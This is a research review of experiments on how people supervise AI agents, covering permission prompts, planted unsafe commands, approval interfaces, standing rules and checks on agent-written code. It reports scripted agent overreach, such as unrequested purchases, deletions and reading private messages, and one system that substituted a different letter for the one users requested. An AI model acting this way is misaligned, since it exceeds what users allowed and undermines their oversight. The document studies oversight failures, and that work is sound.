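Players most often missed the threat "npm run analyze", approving it 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its full text appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether evidence is available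 and whether a person can detect it, and treats both as conditions for monitoring. Here the evidence was available, but most players either didn't read it or didn't understand it.

Players also blocked many commands that Wauters had classed as safe. They blocked a command to delete a folder of generated build files 45% of the time, and one to switch to a company's internal package source 59% of the time. Some of Wauters's classifications are debatable. One command displayed the user's shell configuration file, where some developers store passwords for online services. Wauters classed it as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. A developer with no secrets in that file could reasonably approve the command and still lose points. A planted action therefore gives a clear standard for judging approvals only when the right answer doesn't depend on facts about the user that the researcher can't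 see.

The game has other weaknesses as evidence. Players chose to take part, and they could play repeatedly and learn to recognise its 37 threats. A few people also sent invented scores straight to the server, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. But these problems seem too small to explain why players did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

### Why players caught more than testers

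Testers missed about 86% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, while players missed about 34% of dangerous commands. The gap looks even wider for similar kinds of command, since players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive ones. The two studies differed in how often threats appeared, whether people expected them and how much time they had.

Rare threats are easier to miss. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Epping and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells, and found that students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed one. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed fewer and raised more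 false alarms.

Rarity seems to change people's readiness to report a threat more than their ability to see one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task done by radiologists and airport screeners. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present, with an average shift in their threshold of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The researchers found no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target was present. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the threshold, so the true average may be lower.

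A shift like this could, in principle, account for the whole gap between players and testers, even if both groups were equally skilled. If 34% of commands were threats, as in the game, a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad and always uses the best threshold for the situation would catch about 62% of them. If one command in 50 were a threat, the same reviewer would catch about 3%. The reviewer would match the testers' 13.6% catch rate if they believed that about one command in 17 was a threat. Real people usually consider a missed threat worse than a needless refusal, which would make the drop smaller.

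Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a stronger effect when people learned after every decision whether they were right. Players got this feedback through the freezes, while testers who approved a dangerous command saw nothing go wrong. The visual-search results may therefore overstate how much rarity affected the testers. However, a long run of approvals without visible harm may have felt like confirmation that approving was correct.

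Warning people seems to work differently from making threats common. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails, and the researchers told only half the participants that the study was about phishing. The informed group handled phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They became better at telling phishing from real emails, and the researchers found that a general tendency to call emails fraudulent didn't explain the improvement. If the same applies to permission prompts, players may have recognised more threats because they knew to look for them, as well as being readier to refuse.

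The 60-second limit probably made players worse, so it can't explain why they did better. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) found that people judging whether messages were legitimate were more susceptible to fraud under time pressure. The effect was significant for frauds that threatened a loss, but not for frauds that promised a gain. The limit may also have hidden part of the benefit of warnings and frequent threats. Anthropic reports no time limit for the testers, but they may have felt some pressure to finish their coding tasks.

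Players also showed signs of declining performance within a single minute. They improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end of the round. Wauters points out that they may have been rushing to fit in extra commands before time ran out. Rushing would be different from what affects a developer after 50 prompts in an afternoon.

Comparing the two studies can't separate these causes because the studies differed in nearly every way. Players expected frequent threats and had a minute to respond with nothing else to do, while testers were busy with a coding task and faced a single threat they didn't expect. The people and the commands also differed. To isolate the effect of frequency, a researcher would need to show similar people the same commands and change only the share that were dangerous, then test warnings and time limits separately in the same way. Responses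 to safe commands would also need to be recorded, since a warning and a higher frequency could produce the same catch rate through different combinations of d' and c.

Planting unsafe actions at a realistic frequency requires many more trials. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a laboratory study of phishing, used equal numbers of real and fraudulent emails. It acknowledges that this was unrealistic, but notes that with a realistic split participants would have to assess far more emails. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about 10,000 prompts to see ten dangerous ones. Anthropic's design avoids this by giving one planted command to each of many people, but it provides very little information about any individual.

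Planting threats more often makes measurement easier, but it can also change people's behaviour. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%. Workers missed fewer of these cells when cancerous cells made up 50% of the images with known answers than when they made up 20%. A company could use this effect to keep reviewers alert. But researchers who want to know how people normally behave may make them unusually vigilant by planting threats often enough to measure individuals.

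### Changing what the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues held the frequency of threats constant and changed the information in the prompt. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. After two practice trials, each made 12 decisions about an agent's work with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the decisions were on unsafe requests.

The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is the reorganised prompt from the earlier example of the auditor's email. It shows the action's combined effect directly above the buttons, with links to the supporting events. The ledger does not include a statement that the action breaks the user's rule, because people might then do better simply from being told the answer. The chronological log contains the same facts, so any difference in people's decisions between these two interfaces should come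 from how the facts are arranged.

The table gives the number of approvals with each interface and the participants' average rating of the workload.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the call | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 44.3 |
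| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 37 and safe approvals by 7 when the ledger replaced the short description. Adding facts accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer unsafe approvals, and rearranging those facts accounted for the other 10. Both of the fuller interfaces took much more effort to use than the short description.

In the earlier calculation from pooled decisions, d' rose from 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the ledger, and c, the general readiness to approve, moved from −0.75 to −0.19. The evidence for the change in c is stronger. If all the decisions are treated as independent, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.02 to 1.06 for d' and 0.30 to 0.84 for c. The true intervals are probably wider because each person made 12 related decisions. Pooling also tends to understate d' when people in a group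 use different thresholds. The steady rise in d' across all four interfaces makes a real improvement likely, but the study was too small to measure its size precisely.

Half the requests were unsafe and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so the best value of c would be zero. People with the short description approved requests far more readily than those odds justified, while people with the ledger came much closer to neutral. Participants with the fuller interfaces may have become less ready to approve because they could see how many requests broke the rules and began to expect more violations.

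These participants missed more threats than players of the game, perhaps also partly because the threats were harder to see. People with the short description approved 55% of unsafe requests, even though threats were more common than in the game and there was no 60-second limit. Many of the requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier. Greater suspicion could have made participants refuse more often, but they still wouldn't have known which attachment contained the raw invoice rows.

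The ledger's advantage over the log on unsafe requests is uncertain, as the interval given earlier shows. The effect on safe requests is also unclear. The ledger group's adjusted approval rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, with a 95% credible interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis (publicly commit to their methods before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory.

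The evidence that the ledger saves time is somewhat better. People using it took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision, compared with 38.6 for the log, and the interval for the difference ran from about 0.1 to 11 seconds. Their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly more closely. But faster decisions aren't always better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

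Hossain and colleagues also gave participants only correct statements about each action's effect. In a separate test without participants, the monitor that produces these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and flagged six as lacking enough evidence. A reviewer who had come to rely on the ledger might be especially likely to approve a missed violation, because the screen would show no warning sign. The researchers propose testing this by planting wrong or incomplete summaries and recording whether people catch them.

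## Experiments that change who decides

Yan varied who made each decision, whereas the experiments with planted commands left every decision to a person and varied what that person saw or expected. In August 2026, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport, required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip in a public post, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

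### Three ways to supervise the same day

One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 had an automated reviewer, which allowed some actions and sent the rest to them. The remaining 35 first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
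| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In the other two groups, 94.1% and 96.9% of the required actions still went ahead, so those groups didn't block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

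In this study, Yan had a language model review the task and each requested action in advance, then either allow the action or escalate it to the user. The model could not block anything itself. It allowed eight actions, all of them required, and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreach it escalated. If the model had blocked everything it escalated, no overreach would have gone through, but the user would also have lost three required actions, including a $35 ride to the airport. By contrast, Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers scored its reviewer on what it would block on its own.

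Escalation didn't seem to make people more suspicious, either. In the reviewer group, 7 of the 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people asked to approve every action. The reviewer group also spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. They refused slightly less often, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Research on rare targets would predict more refusals under these conditions.

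### Rules that returned the decision to the user

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so the same people received prompts about most of the overreach later in the day.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach attempts in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 and denied 66. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at a prompt.

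Participants with rules blocked less overreach than people asked to approve every action, mostly because they refused prompts less often, not because of the rules themselves. If they had refused prompts as often as that group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach overall, slightly more than the group did.

Those answers are hard to compare across groups, because people with their own rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Ten of them chose "never" for private information, so the people most opposed to the assistant reading their messages didn't get that prompt. This selection would raise the approval rate among those who did, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even if people had denied every action that their rules settled in advance, they would have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

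It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. Seeing fewer prompts probably isn't the reason, since the reviewer group saw even fewer. People may have felt that choosing "ask" was already a precaution, and so treated the later prompt as a formality. Yan suggests that future experiments collect people's reasons for their rules and approvals.

The study can't show that writing rules caused the difference, because the groups also decided at different times and faced different numbers of prompts. Much of the drop in prompts came from five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, that fell outside the four categories and ran automatically regardless of anyone's rules. Someone who chose "ask" for everything would therefore have seen 13 prompts instead of 18. The "allow" and "never" rules removed about two more prompts per person.

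This also affects how much time rules might save in the long run. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and about 31 seconds writing rules. If they reused the rules on a second day, they might finish about 45 seconds sooner than people who approve everything. Most of that saving would probably come from the five actions that needed no rule.

The gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, without the extra people Yan recruited for the group with its own rules, but that group then had only 16 members. The result doesn't seem to depend on the extra recruits, though the smaller sample makes the size of the gaps less certain. People may also have been readier to approve a lounge pass because they weren't really paying for it.

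### A helpful call to the airport

Participants approved the call to the airport in 98 of 109 prompts, although approving it was a mistake by the task standard. The approval rate was 84% with the automated reviewer, 88% among people asked to decide on every action, and 100% among people whose own rules triggered the prompt.

These 98 clicks could be failures of oversight, or some could be full endorsements of the call, since many travellers would be glad to have someone confirm their flight.

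Exceeding a task is different from acting against the user's wishes. The airport call and the public post about the trip both exceeded the task. The call probably suited most users, but about four in five people who had to approve every action refused the post. An action can also stay within the task and still be unwelcome. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students had assigned the email to a professor but objected to not seeing a preview. A study that labels actions only by whether the task required them would count the airport call as an error and miss the problem with the email.

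Yan's main result holds without the airport call. Excluding it lowers the approval rates for overreach prompts to 32% for people who approved every action, 40% for those with the reviewer and 61% for those with their own rules, which is still well above the other two. But this one popular extra noticeably raised the overall rates, so how often people seem to fail at oversight depends partly on which extras the researcher includes.

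To apply the preference standard, before the simulated day Yan asked participants eight questions about whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. Outcomes matched these answers 75.2% of the time for people who approved every action and 74.1% for people with the reviewer. Writing rules did not clearly improve agreement, which was an estimated 3.3 percentage points lower than with the reviewer (95% confidence interval, 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher).

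Even people with firm preferences often didn't turn them into rules. In 22 cases, someone answered "never" to both questions about a kind of action, or "automatically" to both. Only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

Participants approved the assistant's action in 24 of the 56 prompts where they had earlier said it should "never" take that action and then set an "ask" rule. The earlier questions contained information that the prompts left out, so these approvals don't necessarily show that people failed to protect their own preferences. One question described the assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The prompt during the day described reading recent bank transactions, without saying whether the task required it. Someone who had lost track of the assigned goals might not have noticed that this was unnecessary. Others may have changed their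 minds when they saw a specific request.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. None of the five ratings, which also covered effort and understanding, differed reliably between people with their own rules and either of the other groups. But nobody had told participants which actions went beyond the task, so they could feel in control without knowing how much overreach they had allowed.

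At the end, Yan showed participants the actions that had run and asked whether they were fine with each. These answers come closer to endorsement than clicks do, although Yan's main measures rely on the clicks and the earlier preferences. Even answers given afterwards can be hard to interpret. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI system replaced the cancellation letter people had requested with one asking for a suspension. Of the 60 people in this condition, 45 sent the replacement. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 said they had intended to cancel, and the other 34 said they had intended a suspension. The 34 may have changed their minds before sending the letter, or adjusted their account to fit what they had done.

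### Permissions with narrower limits

People in Yan's study may have chosen "ask" so often because the four categories were too broad. A "never" rule for deletion would protect the old timesheet, but it would also stop the assistant from deleting a duplicate itinerary, which the task required it to do. In the study, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested narrower permissions in a system called ConLeash. If an agent asks to email a brochure to a customer, an ordinary "always allow" would cover any attachment to any recipient, but ConLeash lets the user limit which files the agent may attach and who may receive them.

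The system describes each request by where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the action does. It asks the user to decide again only when a later request would cross limits they have already accepted. Users can also set prohibitions that no later permission can override, such as a ban on sending outsiders any file that isn't in a project folder.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and the usual options. They chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions with the usual options and 46.3% when ConLeash offered narrower versions of it. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. People seem more willing to settle decisions in advance when they can limit what they are agreeing to. ConLeash also presented its options alongside a specific request, which may have made choosing easier than it was for Yan's participants, who wrote their rules before the day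 began.

The breadth of the categories probably explains only part of Yan's result. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of these attempts without stopping any required action. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for this category. They didn't know what requests were coming, so they may have thought it sensible to decide case by case.

Granting lasting permissions more often isn't necessarily an improvement, since each one removes future chances to object. Li and colleagues separately tested how well the software enforced users' limits. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, it caught 99.4% of requests that went beyond what the user had permitted and let 98.3% of harmless ones through. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 requests that crossed a limit. These tests show that the software usually enforces the limits, but not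 whether users would still agree with the limits they chose.

### Fewer overrides, judged by their results

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An algorithm decided how much stock to supply. The researchers randomly assigned workers to have no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override reduces the amount of a product that the algorithm proposed. The researchers judged overrides by what happened next, whereas most permission studies judge them by a label that the researcher has attached to the action.

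Unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit of two, inventory fell by 1.28% and the researchers found no harm to sales. The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives, and products with growing demand.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* suggests one reason why people might reduce orders too much. It examines staff who, after a product sold out, ordered less than an automated system proposed, and attributes this to censorship bias. Sales records don't include customers who arrived after the shelf was empty, so staff who rely on those records underestimate demand. They may then order too little and cause another shortage.

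Zhao and colleagues also calculated local average treatment effects to check whether workers with a limit were choosing better products to override. Workers may override products that they already expect to sell badly, so directly comparing sales of overridden and untouched products would be misleading. The local average treatment effect uses the random assignment to avoid this problem.

Suppose that giving workers the right to override leads them to change one order in ten, and that average sales across all orders then fall by 1%. If the right affects sales only through the changed orders, those orders account for the whole fall, so their sales must have fallen by about 10%, assuming they would otherwise have sold as much as the average order. This effect is "local" because it applies only to orders that workers changed as a result of having the right, so we can't use it to predict what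 would happen if they changed all the others. The estimate could be wrong if the right affected sales in another way, such as by making workers stock the machines more carefully.

Judging overrides by their results can lead to a different conclusion than counting them. The extra interventions by workers with unlimited overrides reduced the company's sales, though a count alone might make these workers look more vigilant than those with only two. Researchers could discover this only by comparing both groups with workers who had no overrides, whose results showed what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Permission studies rarely have such a comparison, since researchers can't let an agent destroy someone's files to measure the harm.

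Sales figures also have limits as a standard. They measure the retailer's interests, not whether a worker would stand by a decision. They work well for frequent decisions whose results appear quickly, but a leaked invoice might cause no measurable loss for months, or the victim might never connect the loss to the leak.

Limiting overrides would be dangerous with some agents. An unnecessary vending order costs a little money, but a user who had already used up two overrides might have to watch an agent delete an archive. The vending result supports making people choose their interventions carefully when mistakes are small and frequent, but not limiting emergency stops.

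A limit also makes it harder to interpret a decision not to intervene. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system in which a human umpire calls each pitch and the players involved can ask an automated camera system to review the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines records from 1,974 games, in which players made 8,447 challenges and the system overturned 53.6% of the contested calls. Players also left many calls unchallenged that the system would have overturned. The paper notes that a player might have accepted the call, failed to notice the error or saved the challenge for later. A vending worker who leaves an order alone could be doing so for any of these reasons, because the limit reduces the worker's capacity to intervene even if their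 propensity stays the same.

### Who has the final say

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 change who has the final say over an AI system while keeping the rest of the task the same. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments from papers dated before April 2025. People managed others' work in 20 of them, while AI systems did so in only two. The AI gave advice in 32. The review covered only papers that described their subject as human-AI teaming, so it probably missed relevant work that used other terms.

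*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is one of the closest tests of a person's control over an agent. Its 248 participants supervised an agent on six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly when people had no control, 47% when they controlled only the plan, 53% when they controlled only execution, and 56% when they controlled both. None of these overall differences was statistically reliable.

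Some corrections helped, though the averages don't show it. On one task, the agent often chose a holiday itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't. But when the agent started with a perfect plan, people who could edit it made it worse on average. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A stronger agent would probably give people fewer errors to correct and more good plans to damage.

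Sele and Chugunova's Oxford Law Blogs post *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes a 2021 experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's scores on a maths test. They could use estimates from either a statistical model or other people, and the researchers told them that both sources were equally accurate on average. When students had to accept an estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by seven percentage points. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, but the loss was not statistically significant for estimates from the model.

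The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust the worst estimates. They therefore provided little protection against the largest errors, although being able to intervene made them more confident in their predictions.

Letting people adjust a system's answers can improve results even when the adjustments make those answers worse, if it persuades people to use a system that is better than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, another earlier study, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm's forecasts over their own when they could modify them, and they performed better as a result.

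*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people can let an AI system make the final decision. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, trying to gain as much value as possible. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own proposed move, and a delegate acted without giving the player a veto. On each turn, players could use the help or act alone.

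When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. But only access to the delegate came with a noticeable gain for the group. Human groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain, and access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 8.4 percentage points. This increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study with similar recruitment and pay, so players weren't randomly assigned to play without AI. Time pressure may also have made the adviser and coach less useful, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI used about 10 of them.

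Like the vending study, this one estimated the effect of actually using the AI. Access to the delegate raised an individual's score by an estimated 0.028, and 64.6% of players used it for at least one proposal. Dividing 0.028 by 0.646 gives an estimated effect of 0.043 for using it. But other players could also benefit from the delegate's offers, so the gain didn't come only from a person's own decision to delegate. Neither the 0.028 nor the 0.043 estimate was statistically significant.

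Players who preferred the adviser may not have been making an informed choice to keep control, because the instructions deliberately didn't tell them that the AI was better at the game than people usually are. If they had known, some might have chosen the delegate, while others might still have preferred to make their own moves, even if that meant doing worse.

Experiments that give a third party the final say over an agent's actions seem to be even rarer. An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), offers some evidence from a child maltreatment hotline, where staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Requiring a second person's approval therefore does not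 necessarily stop people from making useful overrides. Unlike the students predicting test scores, the staff were experienced and making real decisions, and they may have had information that the algorithm lacked.

The baseball system gives a machine the final say, but only when a player asks for a review. Lee and colleagues found that umpires' calls moved closer to the automated strike zone in 2026 than earlier trends would predict, while their ability to distinguish balls from strikes largely followed its existing trend. In approval-decision terms, this looked more like a shift in criterion than an improvement in sensitivity. The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone that year, so the possibility of being overruled may not have caused the shift.

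Tennis umpires also changed their decisions when a machine could overrule them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) found that umpires called balls in 49.0% of the time when the Hawk-Eye tracking system could review their calls, compared with 42.8% without it. People might also approve an AI agent's actions differently if an automated reviewer can overturn their approvals. A difference in approvals before and after such a reviewer is introduced could therefore reflect a change in how people use their authority, even if their opinion of the agent has stayed the same.

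## Laboratory recordings of how people check an agent's work

An approval log doesn't show how carefully someone checked an agent's work, so some researchers record what people do before accepting it, including what they open, test, ask and look at. If the researchers planted a fault in the work, they can also find where each person's checking failed.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described long exchanges with an agent in which they barely thought about its work. One cared only about the end result and mostly replied "yes", "no" or that something hadn't worked. Another started checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Because users can be active without checking carefully, the researchers designed an experiment that measured activity and successful checking separately.

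### Six programming tasks with hidden and visible faults

In the experiment, 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The tasks included adding up members' charges and merging overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

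Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one task came with correct code, one with code that had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks, and one with code that failed the checks and had a comment pointing to the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed.

Software logged prompts, edits, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch measured their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements.

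Dissanayake and colleagues use these records to define three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks they checked, taken from the two ratings. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first answer, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running new tests. Effective oversight means their checking found and corrected the planted defect.

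This measure of effective oversight applies only to tasks with a defect. It doesn't penalize people for needlessly rewriting correct code, so unlike d', it can't separate good judgement from general suspicion.

### Where the checking stopped

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows where checking ended in each case.

| Where the checking ended | Cases |
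|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| The person tested a relevant risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| The person produced revealing evidence but didn't recognise the defect | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The person resolved the defect | 28 |

People went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40, they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. In two other cases, people resolved the defect without a targeted test, at least once by reading and editing the code.

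A study that counted any extra check as oversight would have found oversight in 92% of cases, but people resolved only 39% of the defects. The largest group of failures involved generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

The billing task shows why such checks can fail. The program had to add approved charges to a member's total, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version also ignored refunds. Suppose someone tests it with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30. The correct total is $50, and the faulty program also returns $50. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it can't reveal the defect because it doesn't include a refund. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty program returns $50.

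Nine of the 12 people who received the faulty billing code resolved the defect. Only one of 12 did so in the timetable task, where the program wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. To expose that defect, someone had to test two such classes. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Sorting people's checks into stages also required judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the messages and test code, and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time before they settled their differences.

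People checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks worked better in the second. They resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Some of the improvement came from interpreting evidence correctly more often. When their checks produced evidence of a defect, people recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They may have learned from practice, but they had also just seen their results. One person who had unexpectedly failed a task said they suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterward. The second round may therefore be weaker evidence of how people check work when they have no reason to expect a fault.

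Python skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear association with success.

### After a visible failure

Several participants said that seeing the agent fail made them more careful, but overall, participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

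People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Perhaps the failure made people suspicious and a single success was enough to reassure them. If so, an occasional visible error wouldn't keep reviewers alert for long.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, because just six people had a correct task in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the published counts don't quite match. The two groups add up to 13 resolved defects, while 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate would be 2 of 11, and chance could more easily explain the gap.

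### Confidence after a missed defect

People left 43 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed after they saw the results of the first round, going from 4.17 in that round to 4.09 in the second.

The confidence rating may have been so high partly because participants gave it after they had decided to stop checking. They could keep checking until they were satisfied, so a person with serious doubts would probably have kept working. A high rating may therefore show little more than that the person was ready to hand in the code.

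In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-generated assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs, were correct. They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both. Treating these judgements as approvals gives a d' of about 0.6, which means the programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones only slightly. Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall.

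### Showing people the agent's steps

Many agents display a trace, a record of their actions and stated reasons, so that people can check how the agent reached a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of such displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web.

In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

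The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Citation gave a written answer with links to supporting screenshots. Specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants judged the agent's finished answers and could still open the full trace.

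| Display | Wrong answers judged accurately | Correct answers judged accurately | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 525 s |

Specification did best but took longest. The comparison is rough because each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, and some sets may have been harder. Participants' explanations suggest why Flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the right page, and a diagram of the plan won't show that mistake.

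For the final study, the researchers extended Specification by linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

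People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds to do so with the new display and 271 seconds with the original, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the original display and 4.82 with the new one. With the new display, people were more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one (4.23). With so few participants, the size of the increase between displays is very uncertain, and the interval only just excludes zero.

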